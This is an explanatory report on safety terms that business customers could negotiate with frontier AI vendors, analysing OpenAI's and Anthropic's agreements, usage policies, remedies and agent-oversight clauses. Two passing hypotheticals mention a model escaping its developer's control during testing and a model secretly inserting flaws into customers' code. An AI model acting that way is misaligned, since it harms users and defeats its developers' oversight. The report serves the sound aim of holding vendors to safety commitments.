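# Safety terms that companies can write into contracts with frontier AI vendors

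## How companies buy frontier models and what a safety term would do

A safety term is a contract clause that requires an AI vendor to reduce or disclose risks from its models, including risks to people outside the contract. Vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and sell access to them. Businesses are large customers. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from enterprises that pay by usage, according to its stock-market prospectus (reported in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

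OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it applies when it finds them. But each company writes and can change its framework unilaterally. A customer who wants to hold the vendor to the framework needs its commitments written into a contract, and how hard that is depends first on how the customer buys the model.

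### Three ways to buy

The quickest way to buy access to a frontier model is to accept the vendor's terms online. A developer opens an account, enters a payment card and starts sending requests to the model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* take effect on first use, even if the customer never clicks to agree. Anthropic can change them on thirty days' notice, but both parties must sign any other amendment. A customer who buys this way has no opportunity to ask for a safety term and usually has no contact at the vendor.

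Larger customers tend to sign an order form, which sets the products, the price and the length of the deal. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has an enterprise agreement that both sides sign, with separate order forms under it. Signing gives the buyer a chance to ask for terms, and it also gives some stability. Under the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI cannot apply later updates to an order form that both sides have signed, except for changes the law requires and terms for newly launched features. Not every signed contract is negotiated, though. About two years after ChatGPT's launch, Steve Charkoudian and Omer Tene, partners at the law firm Goodwin, wrote for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that there were off-the-shelf agreements for individuals and small businesses, enterprise versions for bigger firms, and negotiated deals for only the largest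 customers. They added that more protection typically meant a higher price.

The remaining way to buy is through an intermediary, often a cloud provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models alongside their own computing services, and their marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), drawing on a draft prospectus obtained by Reuters, reports that Amazon and Google collect the customer's money, keep roughly 16 cents of each dollar, and can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Anthropic still treats itself as the principal in the sale, because it sets the price and delivers the service. In other cases the cloud company makes the promises itself, as Microsoft does about customer data in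 its Azure OpenAI service. A buyer using an intermediary therefore has to find out what each company owes it before it can ask for anything more.

The intermediary can also be a software company. A law firm that buys a document-review tool built on Claude, Anthropic's model, may have a contract only with the toolmaker. The toolmaker can promise to pass on any warning it receives, but it can't promise that Anthropic will run a particular test unless Anthropic has promised the toolmaker the same thing.

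### How the documents stack

Whichever way a company buys, the contract usually consists of several documents: an order form, a main agreement, terms for particular products, and policies such as the usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the models. These are joined through incorporation by reference, which means that when a contract names an outside document as part of itself, that document binds the parties as if they had copied it in. A document that the contract doesn't name is generally not part of it. Anthropic's terms name the usage policy, the data processing addendum, the pricing page and a few others, and state that these make up the parties' entire understanding, so a safety promise elsewhere on Anthropic's website is, on the face of it, not part of the contract.

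Contract documents written at different times by different people sometimes conflict, and an order-of-precedence clause determines which one prevails. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement ranks the order form first, followed by the service-specific terms, the main agreement and the policies. OpenAI has since replaced that text, and ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to published terms, dates the current version to January 1, 2026. The current version appears to keep this ranking, because OpenAI's version for US government buyers, which the government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026, has the same order.

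This can undo a clause that took months to negotiate. Suppose a buyer persuades OpenAI to promise, in the main agreement, ninety days' notice before it withdraws any tool the buyer's staff rely on. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) allow the company to remove GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build, at any time and without notice. The terms also prevail over the customer's agreement in a conflict, so the promise would not protect GPTs. The same promise should hold if it is in the order form. A careful buyer would still state there that the clause overrides the service terms by name, because OpenAI defines the "agreement" that those terms override so broadly that it could be argued to include the order form.

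Two other documents, the customer's purchase order and a reseller's order form, are unsuitable for a safety term. Large companies often send suppliers purchase orders containing their own conditions, but OpenAI's agreement makes those conditions void. When a customer buys through a reseller, the "order form" in OpenAI's definition is a document between the customer and the reseller. It ranks first among the contract documents, but OpenAI has not signed it, and a reseller probably could not use it to commit OpenAI to a new safety duty. Anthropic's online terms contain no ranking, so a buyer who gets a signed amendment from Anthropic should write the ranking into it.

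### What a broken promise is worth

A contract's warranties and indemnities affect what happens when a vendor breaks a promise. A warranty is a promise that a stated fact is true or will stay true. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, and otherwise sells them "as is". An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's costs when an outsider brings a claim against it. OpenAI and Anthropic indemnify paying customers, with some exceptions, against claims that the service infringes copyright or other intellectual property.

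A liability cap is the most that one party can be made to pay the other. Anthropic sets it at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months and excludes lost profits. Outside the indemnities, a customer that pays $500,000 a year could recover at most $500,000, however large its losses from the breach.

A material breach is one serious enough to entitle the other side to end the contract. The party at fault usually first gets a cure period, which is time to fix the problem. Both companies' standard agreements give thirty days. This works well for an unpaid invoice but badly for a safety promise. A vendor that released a model without a promised test could run the test three weeks later and argue that it had cured the breach, even though the public had been using the untested model in the meantime.

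A third-party beneficiary is someone outside a contract whom the parties intend to benefit and who can therefore enforce it. OpenAI's agreement rules out such beneficiaries, so a member of the public harmed by a model would have little chance of enforcing a promise OpenAI had made to a bank. Anthropic's terms have no clause about third-party beneficiaries.

### Whom a term protects

Most terms that business customers negotiate protect the customers themselves. A vendor promises, for example, not to train its models on the customer's data, to defend the customer in a copyright suit, or to keep the service running for a stated share of each month. If the vendor breaks one of these terms, the customer bears the loss and so has a strong reason to complain.

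A public-protecting term covers people who are not party to the contract. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, or thieves copy the numerical weights that make up the model and run it without safeguards, the victims may have no connection with any customer. Some clauses protect both the customer and the public. Charkoudian and Tene list the commitments that buyers request in AI addenda, the supplements on AI that companies now attach to ordinary commercial contracts. Two of these commitments come close to safety terms. One is that the vendor has put a risk-management framework in place, and the other is that it will tell the customer about any issue affecting the "reliability, safety or security" of the AI system. A bank could want both purely to protect itself. But the notice covers the system the bank has bought, so it would probably not cover an unreleased model that escaped its developer's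 control during testing, which may be the more dangerous event.

A customer has reason to use its bargaining power to protect strangers, partly because a vendor's accidents can also affect its customers. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes that its services are at risk or under attack, or that the law forbids it to provide them. It accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. A stolen model or a regulator's order could therefore halt the operations of a customer who had done nothing wrong.

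Perhaps the better argument is that customers can ask for safety terms, while members of the public who are at risk from a model have no contract with its developer and no payments to withhold. Company law gives them little recourse. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its status as a public benefit corporation requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But Delaware law, which governs the company, lets stockholders, and not customers or bystanders, enforce that duty. A customer with a safety term could also hold the developer to account, and would have money at stake.

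However, the customer who asks for a safety term bears the burden of getting it while everyone shares the benefit, so each customer has a reason to wait for another to go first. Contract damages also compensate the party who sues only for its own loss, and the customer may have no loss when the harm falls on strangers. A term meant to protect the public is therefore close to worthless if it relies on damages, even before the liability cap applies. The parties could agree on a fixed sum in advance, but a court may treat it as a penalty and refuse to enforce it if it bears no relation to any loss. A right to end the contract with a refund, or an order compelling the vendor to do what it agreed to do, is a more promising remedy.

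### The five demands

A buyer who accepts that argument could ask a frontier vendor for five things. Each clause has to state what the vendor must do and when, and the buyer has to know how it would prove a breach and what remedy it would get.

The broadest safety term requires the vendor to follow its own safety framework by running the tests and applying the safeguards listed there. The duty would normally apply when the vendor releases a new model or when a test shows that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. A breach is hard to prove because the vendor holds the evidence and the customer sees only what the vendor chooses to publish. A usable clause would therefore require a certificate of compliance at each release, signed by a senior officer. The certificate would not reveal the test data, but it would give the customer a specific statement to challenge if it turned out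 to be false. The obvious remedy is to let the customer end the contract and get a refund. The clause must also specify which version of the framework applies, since a promise to follow "the current version" lets the vendor weaken its duty by revising the framework.

Incident notification is a narrower term that would require the vendor to tell the customer about a safety incident within a set time, say 72 hours after learning of it. Business contracts commonly require notice of a security incident, meaning unauthorised access to systems or customer data. A safety incident would include dangerous behaviour by a model, loss of control over it, its theft or its serious misuse, whether or not anyone accessed customer data. To prove that a notice was late, the customer needs to know when the vendor learned of the incident, and will often find out only if a regulator or journalist makes the date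 public. A late notice can't be cured, so the clause should not include a cure period. It could let the customer suspend use and payments immediately, and end the contract after a serious failure.

Access for outside evaluators would ease the problem of proof. The vendor would let an independent organisation test its models and inspect its safeguards, every year or before each major release, and would share the findings with customers. OpenAI already offers something similar for security. Once a year, a customer can request the latest independent audit report on the company's security controls, which the customer must keep confidential. An outright refusal of access is easy to prove because the evaluator knows of it immediately. Inadequate access is harder to prove, since an evaluator who gets two days with a finished model has literally had access, so the clause needs to spell out what the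 evaluator may examine and publish. Money is a poor substitute for a missing evaluation, so the natural remedy would be an order requiring the vendor to give access, with termination of the contract as a fallback.

Of the safety terms a customer might ask for, notice of model changes is the closest to ordinary commercial interest. Vendors retire models, replace them and adjust the safety filters around them, and any of this can break a customer's product or alter how readily the model gives dangerous answers. The clause would require the vendor to warn the customer in advance, and it would have to list which changes count, since a vendor can change a model's behaviour while keeping its name. The customer can collect its own evidence by putting the same few hundred questions every week to a pinned version, a fixed release that it calls by name, and recording when the answers shift. Models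 vary from one run to the next, so a single odd reply proves little, but a shift across the whole set is hard to attribute to chance. The customer's remedy might then be several more months of the old version or the right to end the contract.

Finally, a termination right would let the customer leave if the vendor broke a safety term, or if a stated event occurred regardless of fault, such as the theft of a model. The vendor would have to refund prepaid fees and waive what remained of any minimum commitment, the amount a customer owes over the contract term whether or not it uses the service. Public events are the safest triggers, because a customer that terminates on mistaken grounds may itself be in breach. The value of the right depends on what the customer has signed. Anyone on Anthropic's online terms can already leave at any time, for any reason. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a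 customer with a minimum commitment owes the whole unpaid balance at once if the contract ends early, unless the customer ended it for cause. More buyers may soon have minimum commitments. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been trying to move enterprises into multi-year deals that they cannot cancel, with minimum spends in exchange for lower rates.

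## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard agreements promise and reserve

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises in its standard agreement to follow its safety framework, to tell customers about safety incidents or to let outsiders test its models. Each agreement contains a few clauses that a buyer could build on, but also lets the vendor change much of what it has promised. The table compares Anthropic's commercial terms, as they stood in November 2026, with OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025.

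| Demand | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the safety framework | No promise, but Anthropic undertakes to obey the laws that apply to its service | No promise, but OpenAI warrants that the service matches its documentation |
| Report safety incidents | No promise in the main terms | No promise in the main agreement |
| Admit outside evaluators | No promise | A copy of a security audit report once a year, on request |
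| Give notice of model changes | No set notice period in the main terms | Notice of updates that materially reduce functionality |
| Release the customer | The customer can leave at any time | The customer can leave after an uncured breach, an insolvency or certain cutbacks |

The version that took effect in January 2026 seems to have kept most of the May 2025 text. The sentences ConductAtlas quotes from the newer version, including the one on leaving after functionality is cut back, match the older version word for word. The OpenAI agreement for US government buyers also has the same section numbers. These matches don't cover every clause, so a buyer should check the section numbers below against the current agreement.

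### Promises a buyer could build on

OpenAI warrants that its services match their documentation, which it defines as whatever documentation it gives the customer "or otherwise makes publicly available". That may include system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that OpenAI usually publishes with major models. If so, OpenAI has arguably warranted the safeguards those cards describe. Suppose a card describes a filter that blocks requests for help with making pathogens, and OpenAI later switches the filter off. A customer could then give notice of breach, and end the contract if OpenAI didn't restore the filter within thirty days.

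OpenAI would answer that documentation means technical instructions for developers. Its service terms use the word that way when they direct API customers to the documentation on its developer site. The safety framework is even harder to count as documentation than system cards are, because it mostly describes how the company will behave rather than what the service does. A buyer could settle the point by adding system cards to the definition of documentation in the order form. This small edit is probably easier to get than a new warranty.

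Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to enter the contract and that doing so doesn't violate its corporate rules. Otherwise it provides the service "as is" and disclaims any promise that the outputs are accurate or complete. But section D.1 of its terms requires each party to comply with the laws that apply to it, which for Anthropic means the laws on providing the service. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, aims to make the largest developers follow their own published frameworks. If Anthropic violated such a law, it might also breach its contracts with business customers. A customer would still have to show that the law concerned the provision of the service, which would be difficult if the violation involved a model that Anthropic used only internally. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement contains no general promise by OpenAI to obey the law.

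OpenAI's promise about security is probably the best template for a safety framework clause. In section 5.1, OpenAI agrees to comply with a separate document called the Security Measures. It may update that document, but the customer may leave if an update materially weakens the security of the services as a whole. If the clause referred to OpenAI's safety framework instead, it would oblige OpenAI to follow the framework and let customers leave if an update materially weakened it. OpenAI has already accepted this structure for security, so a buyer wouldn't be asking for an unfamiliar kind of clause.

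Any such clause should also cover previews. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, including anything it labels a preview or early access. It also warns that beta services have not gone through the same security measures and auditing as its other services. A vendor that launched its newest model as a preview would owe customers very little, even though people understand a new model's risks least.

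### Who can change the terms

Section M.3 lets Anthropic change its terms without notifying customers directly. An update takes effect thirty days after Anthropic posts it or the customer otherwise receives notice, except that updates responding to a change in the law apply immediately. Updates aren't retroactive, so a breach committed before an update remains a breach. M.3 makes no exception for customers with signed amendments, so a buyer who gets one should add a term saying that M.3 doesn't apply to it.

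OpenAI's equivalent, section 16.13, requires reasonable notice, and posting on its website counts. The customer gets thirty days' notice only if OpenAI decides "in its sole judgment" that the update materially affects the customer's rights or obligations. Other updates take effect on the day OpenAI posts them, and a customer who keeps using the service accepts them. A customer who objects may stop using the service or terminate under section 11, but that section allows a customer to terminate only for an uncured breach or an insolvency, and a permitted update is neither. In practice, a customer who stops using the service because of an update must still pay any minimum commitment.

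The exception that protects signed order forms from most updates is therefore valuable. It doesn't cover automated ordering pages, even though OpenAI's definition of an order form includes the web page where a customer buys. Two customers could pay the same price for the same product, yet only the one who signed an order form would be protected from most updates.

A customer can also lose this protection unintentionally. The customer is bound by the version of OpenAI's policies, including the usage policies and service terms, in force on the latest of three dates: the agreement's effective date, the date of the customer's most recent order form, or the last renewal date. A customer who signs a new order form in March for fifty extra licences may therefore accept the March version of every policy. An older OpenAI agreement for government buyers instead held the customer to the policies in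 effect on the agreement's effective date. A buyer who wants to lock in one version of a safety framework could borrow that wording.

All this strengthens the case for putting a safety term in a signed order form, with a sentence that overrides the service terms by name. That sentence should cover later versions too, because OpenAI revised the service terms on November 13, 2026, while the services agreement that ConductAtlas captured in October was still dated January. The order form should also state that the safety term continues through renewals and into new order forms. A salesperson's assurances are no substitute, because the services agreement supersedes all earlier written and oral communications.

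Under Section 10 of OpenAI's agreement, neither party may make a public statement about the agreement without the other's written permission. A bank that negotiated a safety term couldn't announce it without that permission, so other buyers wouldn't learn that OpenAI had agreed to one. A buyer who hopes to set a precedent should ask for permission to publish the clause.

In the version of its agreement for US government buyers, OpenAI can make material updates to the terms only if both sides sign. An addendum to that version attributes its changes to conflicts with procurement law. This shows that OpenAI can work with customers who must consent to new terms, but a private buyer asking for the same right can't rely on procurement law.

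### How far California law limits one-sided changes

California law governs both companies' agreements with customers outside Europe, and Irish law governs those with customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. California courts have put some limits on a company's power to rewrite its own contracts, mostly in cases that consumers brought.

The best-known case on notice is *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007). After taking over Joe Douglas's telephone service, Talk America posted a revised contract on its website, with new charges and an arbitration clause. Douglas used the service for four years and alleged that nobody had told him about the changes. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the revised contract did not bind him, because a person can't accept an offer without knowing of it and customers have no duty to keep checking a website for new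 terms.

A business could make the same argument against an update that Anthropic had only posted. But the business agreed at the outset that posting would be enough, and the decision in *Douglas* did not depend on such a clause. A company with its own lawyers would also find it harder than a telephone subscriber did to argue that it didn't know about the change. The vendor can avoid most of the problem by emailing its customers.

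*Badie v. Bank of America* (1998) concerned what a company may change by giving notice. The bank's agreements with account holders let it change the terms, and it sent them a notice with their monthly statements requiring them to take disputes to arbitration or a similar private process. The California Court of Appeal refused to enforce the new clause. The original agreements hadn't covered dispute resolution, and the court did not accept that customers had given the bank power to add terms on a new subject. It relied partly on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty that California law reads into every contract.

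*Badie* would help a buyer of AI services more against an update that adds a new subject to the agreement than against one that loosens an existing promise. If a vendor used an update to ban customers from publishing their own safety tests, a subject its agreement had never covered, the customer would have a decent argument that the power to update didn't allow this. If the vendor instead replaced a 72-hour deadline for incident notices with "as soon as practicable", the subject wouldn't be new, and the customer would have to prove bad faith. That is hard when the vendor can point to a business reason.

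The illusory-promise doctrine would probably not help a buyer whose vendor can delete a safety promise at will. A promise is illusory if the person who makes it remains free not to keep it. Such a safety promise seems to fit that definition, but nobody can enforce an illusory promise. California courts often uphold promises like this by reading in a duty of good faith, or by pointing to limits on the power to change them. Anthropic's notice period and its ban on retroactive changes are such limits, so a court would probably treat a safety promise in Anthropic's terms as binding until an update removed it.

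The implied covenant of good faith may not add much beyond that. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a company had reserved the right not to market recordings by the singer Tom Waits at all. The Court of Appeal declined to use the covenant to restrict that right, because the company had given other things of value under the contract, so its promise was not illusory. A frontier vendor supplies a service in return for its fees, so it could make the same argument about an express power to update its terms. Most disputes would also go to an arbitrator, and California courts generally don't correct an arbitrator's mistakes of law. A buyer whose signed clause excludes later updates wouldn't need any of these arguments.

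### Leaving, and what it costs

Under Anthropic's online terms, a customer can end the agreement at any time, and Anthropic can end it on thirty days' notice without giving a reason. This weakens any safety commitment added to those terms. For example, if Anthropic agreed to an outside evaluation every December, it could give notice at the end of October and no longer be obliged to have that year's evaluation done. To prevent this, the buyer would need Anthropic to waive its termination right for a fixed period, and Anthropic would probably want the buyer to commit to the same period.

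OpenAI has given up more freedom to terminate. Its May 2025 agreement doesn't let it terminate at will, but it can do so after an uncured breach or an insolvency, and in some cases over an infringement claim. The customer has the same rights to terminate for breach and insolvency, plus two that arise when OpenAI cuts something back.

The first, in section 2.3, applies when an update materially reduces the functionality of the services. OpenAI must email the customer, who then has five business days to give thirty days' written notice that it is leaving. That is a short time for a large company, where the email may go to an administrator who has never read the contract. The trigger also works badly for safety. Removing a safety filter lets the service do more, so OpenAI owes no notice and the customer can't leave. Adding a filter that refuses more requests might reduce functionality, so customers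 could leave because OpenAI had made the model safer.

The second, in section 5.1, applies when OpenAI materially weakens its security measures. The customer again has five business days, but they run from the update itself. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to announce the update, so the right could expire before the customer knows it exists. For government buyers, OpenAI counts the five days from when the customer becomes aware of the update, and a private buyer could easily request the same term.

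The minimum commitment is the harder problem. Under section 11.3, its unpaid balance falls due at once unless the customer terminated "for cause". If a customer committed to spend $3 million over three years, has paid $1 million, and leaves because OpenAI has weakened its security, it owes the other $2 million unless that reason counts as "cause".

The agreement never defines "for cause", so the two sides could disagree about what it means. OpenAI could argue that it has its usual meaning of ending a contract because the other side broke it. On that reading, an update is not a breach, because sections 2.3 and 5.1 allow OpenAI to make it, and the balance is due. OpenAI could add that when it intends to give refunds, it writes them into the agreement. In section 13.3, for example, it promises to return prepaid amounts if it ends the agreement over an infringement claim.

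The customer would argue that terminating the agreement also ends its minimum commitment. Section 6.1 makes the commitment non-cancellable except where the agreement specifically permits otherwise, and section 5.1 lets the customer terminate the agreement and "associated Order Forms", which contain the commitment. The right to terminate would also be worth little if the customer still had to pay the full commitment. California law allows a court to read an ambiguity against the party that wrote the contract. Anthropic's terms try to prevent this by declaring that neither party is the drafter, but OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no such clause.

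The customer probably has the better argument under section 5.1. The outcome under section 2.3 is less certain because that section mentions only the agreement, not the order forms. A buyer can avoid the dispute by adding one sentence to the order form saying that termination under section 2.3, section 5.1 or the safety term counts as termination for cause and entitles the customer to a refund of prepaid fees. OpenAI's government version omits the payment on termination, and OpenAI refunds unused fees if it discontinues a service the customer has contracted for.

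These terms have changed without any customer negotiating them. Under OpenAI's *Business terms* of November 2023, a customer that hadn't bought the service for a committed period could terminate at any time by deleting its account, and the termination section didn't make unpaid commitments due early. The agreement that replaced those terms took effect on May 31, 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum. It dropped the express right to leave at any time and added the requirement to pay outstanding commitments on termination.

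Some of the changes helped customers. In 2023, OpenAI could terminate the agreement to prevent a credible risk of harm or liability, but by May 2025 that kind of risk allowed it only to suspend access. The 2023 agreement also listed specific security measures in the contract itself, including multi-factor authentication for employees and a logging and incident response process. The later agreement relies on a separate document that OpenAI can update, but gives customers the five-day right to leave in return. A buyer who prefers the older wording can at least show OpenAI that it once offered that wording to everyone.

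### Suspension

Suspending access stops the service without ending the contract. Anthropic may suspend access in response to attacks or legal bans. It may also do so if a customer's users break the usage policy, if a supplier cuts off something Anthropic needs to provide access, or if providing the service would materially increase Anthropic's costs. The cost clause could cover any such increase or only one caused by a law. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer and to restore access once the problem ends.

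OpenAI may suspend access when the law requires it, when a customer violates the agreement or policies, or when it needs to deal with a "security emergency". That term covers only dangerous use of the services by the customer or its users, so a danger from the model itself would not obviously fit. If OpenAI discovered that a model was inserting flaws into customers' code, it would probably have to withdraw the model as an update under section 2.3. That clause does not bar OpenAI from acting immediately, but it gives customers a right to leave.

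Lawyers who negotiate uptime usually try to narrow a vendor's right to suspend service. A buyer who also wants safety terms should be careful about narrowing it, because the public benefits when a vendor can withdraw a dangerous model within the hour, and exposure to large claims would give the vendor a reason to wait. The buyer could leave the emergency power intact and ask for a written explanation within a few days, along with a pause in its minimum commitment while the service is down. If Anthropic's right to suspend because of rising costs applies to costs in general, it has nothing to do with safety, and the buyer could reasonably ask to limit or remove it.

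### Damages and court orders

OpenAI and Anthropic both cap their liability at twelve months' fees. The cap is lower for a new customer. A company that pays $40,000 a month and suffers a breach at the end of its first month could recover at most $40,000. Anthropic also excludes the cost of obtaining substitute services, so a customer who had to switch quickly to a more expensive model couldn't claim the difference.

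The two caps differ most when a vendor breaks a promise on purpose. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic lifts its cap only for its indemnity obligations, though the cap applies only as far as the law allows. California law doesn't let a company limit its liability for wilful injury. But in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme court held that parties may limit damages for a deliberate breach of contract if the breach violates no independent legal duty. Anthropic could therefore deliberately skip a test it had promised a customer and still rely on its cap. To rely on its own cap in the same situation, OpenAI would have to argue that a deliberate breach of contract is not "wilful misconduct", which its agreement doesn't define.

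OpenAI makes a further exception for breaches of its security measures, which lets a customer recover indirect losses such as lost profits, up to the overall cap. The parties could add breaches of a safety term to these exceptions, which would help a bank whose business stopped after an incident.

In the government version, OpenAI lifts the limits on its liability for personal injury or death caused by the "licensor's" negligence. The agreement doesn't call OpenAI the "licensor" anywhere else, so the sentence probably came from a government template. Private buyers can still point to it as an example of OpenAI accepting uncapped liability for physical harm. Members of the public couldn't claim under it, because the government version also rules out third-party beneficiaries.

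Anthropic's terms are better than OpenAI's for a buyer who wants an order compelling the vendor to act. Anthropic sends disputes to arbitration after 45 days of informal talks, but section J.3 still lets either side seek equitable relief, which includes an order to perform a promise. OpenAI's period for talks is 60 days, and its terms exempt from arbitration only orders to stop misuse of the services or infringement of intellectual property. Under OpenAI's terms, a buyer who wanted to enforce a promise to evaluate a model before release might have to wait 60 days, and the model could be on sale by then. The safety term should therefore allow the buyer to go straight to court for an urgent order. Both vendors also bar class actions, so customers who received the same broken promise generally can't sue as a group.

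### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

The large cloud providers promise longer notice. In their 2025 terms, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services generally promised twelve months' notice before discontinuing a service or a material function. Amazon made exceptions where the delay would be burdensome, create a security problem or break the law. However, an individual model may not count as a service under these terms, and providers retire models on separate schedules.

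Their rules on changing the contract differed more. Amazon could amend its customer agreement by posting a new version, which took effect immediately. Google usually allowed thirty days for material changes. Microsoft's agreement protected customers most. Most changes to its general terms did not apply until the customer accepted them, and product-specific terms stayed fixed for each subscription period. Microsoft could still refuse new orders from a customer who declined the changes.

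All three limited damages to roughly a year's fees, and Amazon counted only the fees for the service that had caused the claim. None of the promises covers how the developer tested a model or what it does when a test reveals a danger. A buyer can still borrow Microsoft's approach to amendment. Because Microsoft sells to businesses on a huge scale, it is harder for a frontier vendor to argue that it couldn't operate without the power to change its contracts without the customer's agreement.

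## Usage policies and the safety duties they place on customers

In the standard agreements, the customer owes nearly all of the detailed safety duties, most of which are in the usage policy. Anthropic makes its policy part of the contract in section D.2 of its commercial terms, and section 3.3 of OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbids customers from using the services in ways that violate its policies. A customer who breaks the usage policy therefore breaks the contract, even though the vendor wrote the policy and can revise it on its own. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, and the current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20.

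### Banned uses

OpenAI and Anthropic both ban weapons development, attacks on other people's computer systems, fraud, election interference and the sexual exploitation of children. Their lists differ slightly, with OpenAI banning real-money gambling and political campaigning, and Anthropic banning erotic content and "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models. Most of these bans protect people who have no contract with either company. The vendors are thus willing to put terms that protect the public in a contract, at least when the customer has to follow them.

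A few of the bans also limit what a customer can find out about the model. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic prohibits jailbreaking (tricking a model into producing harmful output) without its permission. OpenAI does allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", so a bank may measure how accurately a model reads loan applications. But if the bank sends the model a few hundred dangerous requests every week to see whether its refusals are weakening, OpenAI could call that unsolicited safety testing. A buyer that plans to collect its own evidence of model changes should get written permission first, preferably in the order form.

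OpenAI also prohibits customers from using its models' outputs to train competing models. It says the new model could pick up the capabilities without the safeguards. OpenAI's explanation begins with the principle that capable models need safeguards proportionate to their risks before deployment. A court would probably read this principle as the reason for a restriction on customers, though a customer could argue that it also binds OpenAI because it appears in a contract document and mentions no particular developer. A buyer could ask OpenAI to repeat the principle in the order form as its own promise.

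### High-risk uses

Anthropic places extra requirements on companies that use its models in eleven areas where a bad recommendation could harm someone's health, finances or legal rights, including medicine, credit, insurance, housing and employment. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before the company acts on it or gives it to someone as advice. The company must also tell the person affected that it used AI. For example, an insurer that uses Claude to assess claims can pay a claim in full without human review where the law permits, but a qualified person must review any refusal or partial payment.

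Separate rules cover machines that could injure people, such as vehicles and factory presses. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, and the machine must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Any limits on speed, force or temperature have to come from the equipment itself or from a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output.

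These requirements now apply to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation, including an employer ranking job applicants. An earlier version of the policy, announced in Anthropic's *Usage Policy update*, limited them to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications, but a company that has only used Claude internally may have new duties.

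OpenAI's shorter rule bars customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review, and its list of areas adds critical infrastructure and product safety components. OpenAI doesn't specify who must do the review or how thorough it must be. In its help article *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements*, OpenAI mentions its own technical safeguards but expects customers to avoid the prohibited uses themselves.

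### Checks, suspension and exceptions

Section D.2 of Anthropic's terms requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their compliance with the usage policy, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. Customers have no matching right to ask Anthropic whether it is complying with its safety framework. A buyer could propose the same term with the parties reversed. Anthropic would find it awkward to call this unreasonable, but it could fairly object that it would have to answer thousands of customers.

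The vendors can act quickly on a violation. Anthropic's main terms let it suspend a customer when it "reasonably believes" that the customer or one of its users is breaking the policy. The policy sets a lower threshold, allowing Anthropic to limit, suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation. Both texts are part of the contract and no clause gives one precedence over the other, so a buyer should ask Anthropic to confirm that the higher threshold applies. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else", and it lets customers appeal. A vendor can suspend a customer without showing that it lost money, and a buyer with a safety term would want a remedy that works the same way.

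Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. The count doesn't separate businesses from individuals, so it is little help in estimating how often a large customer loses access.

Both companies make exceptions to their rules. Anthropic runs verification programmes for customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences who need its safeguards adjusted, and it may tailor its restrictions for some governments. OpenAI may exempt a specific partner after considering, among other things, the partner's safeguards and compliance commitments, and it may put the conditions in writing. So the vendors agree safety terms with individual customers, at least when a customer wants to do something the policy forbids, and such a customer could ask the vendor for a promise in return.

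Anthropic was evidently prepared to lose the Pentagon, a very large customer, over two usage restrictions. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California struck down one such designation in August. That ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. On October 13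 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The Pentagon wanted fewer safety duties for itself, so the dispute is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a buyer who wanted Anthropic to take on more.

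### Oversight of agents

AI agents take actions such as sending emails or buying goods. Section 14 of OpenAI's service terms of November 13, 2026 covers OpenAI's "dots" and related agentic features. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and is responsible for what it does and shares on the customer's behalf. The customer must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and communications. If an agent makes a mistaken payment, the customer must raise it with the bank or payment provider.

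Section 14 may not cover agents that a customer builds itself, but other terms give the customer similar responsibilities. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, and Anthropic's usage policy makes them responsible for ensuring that their agents comply with the policy.

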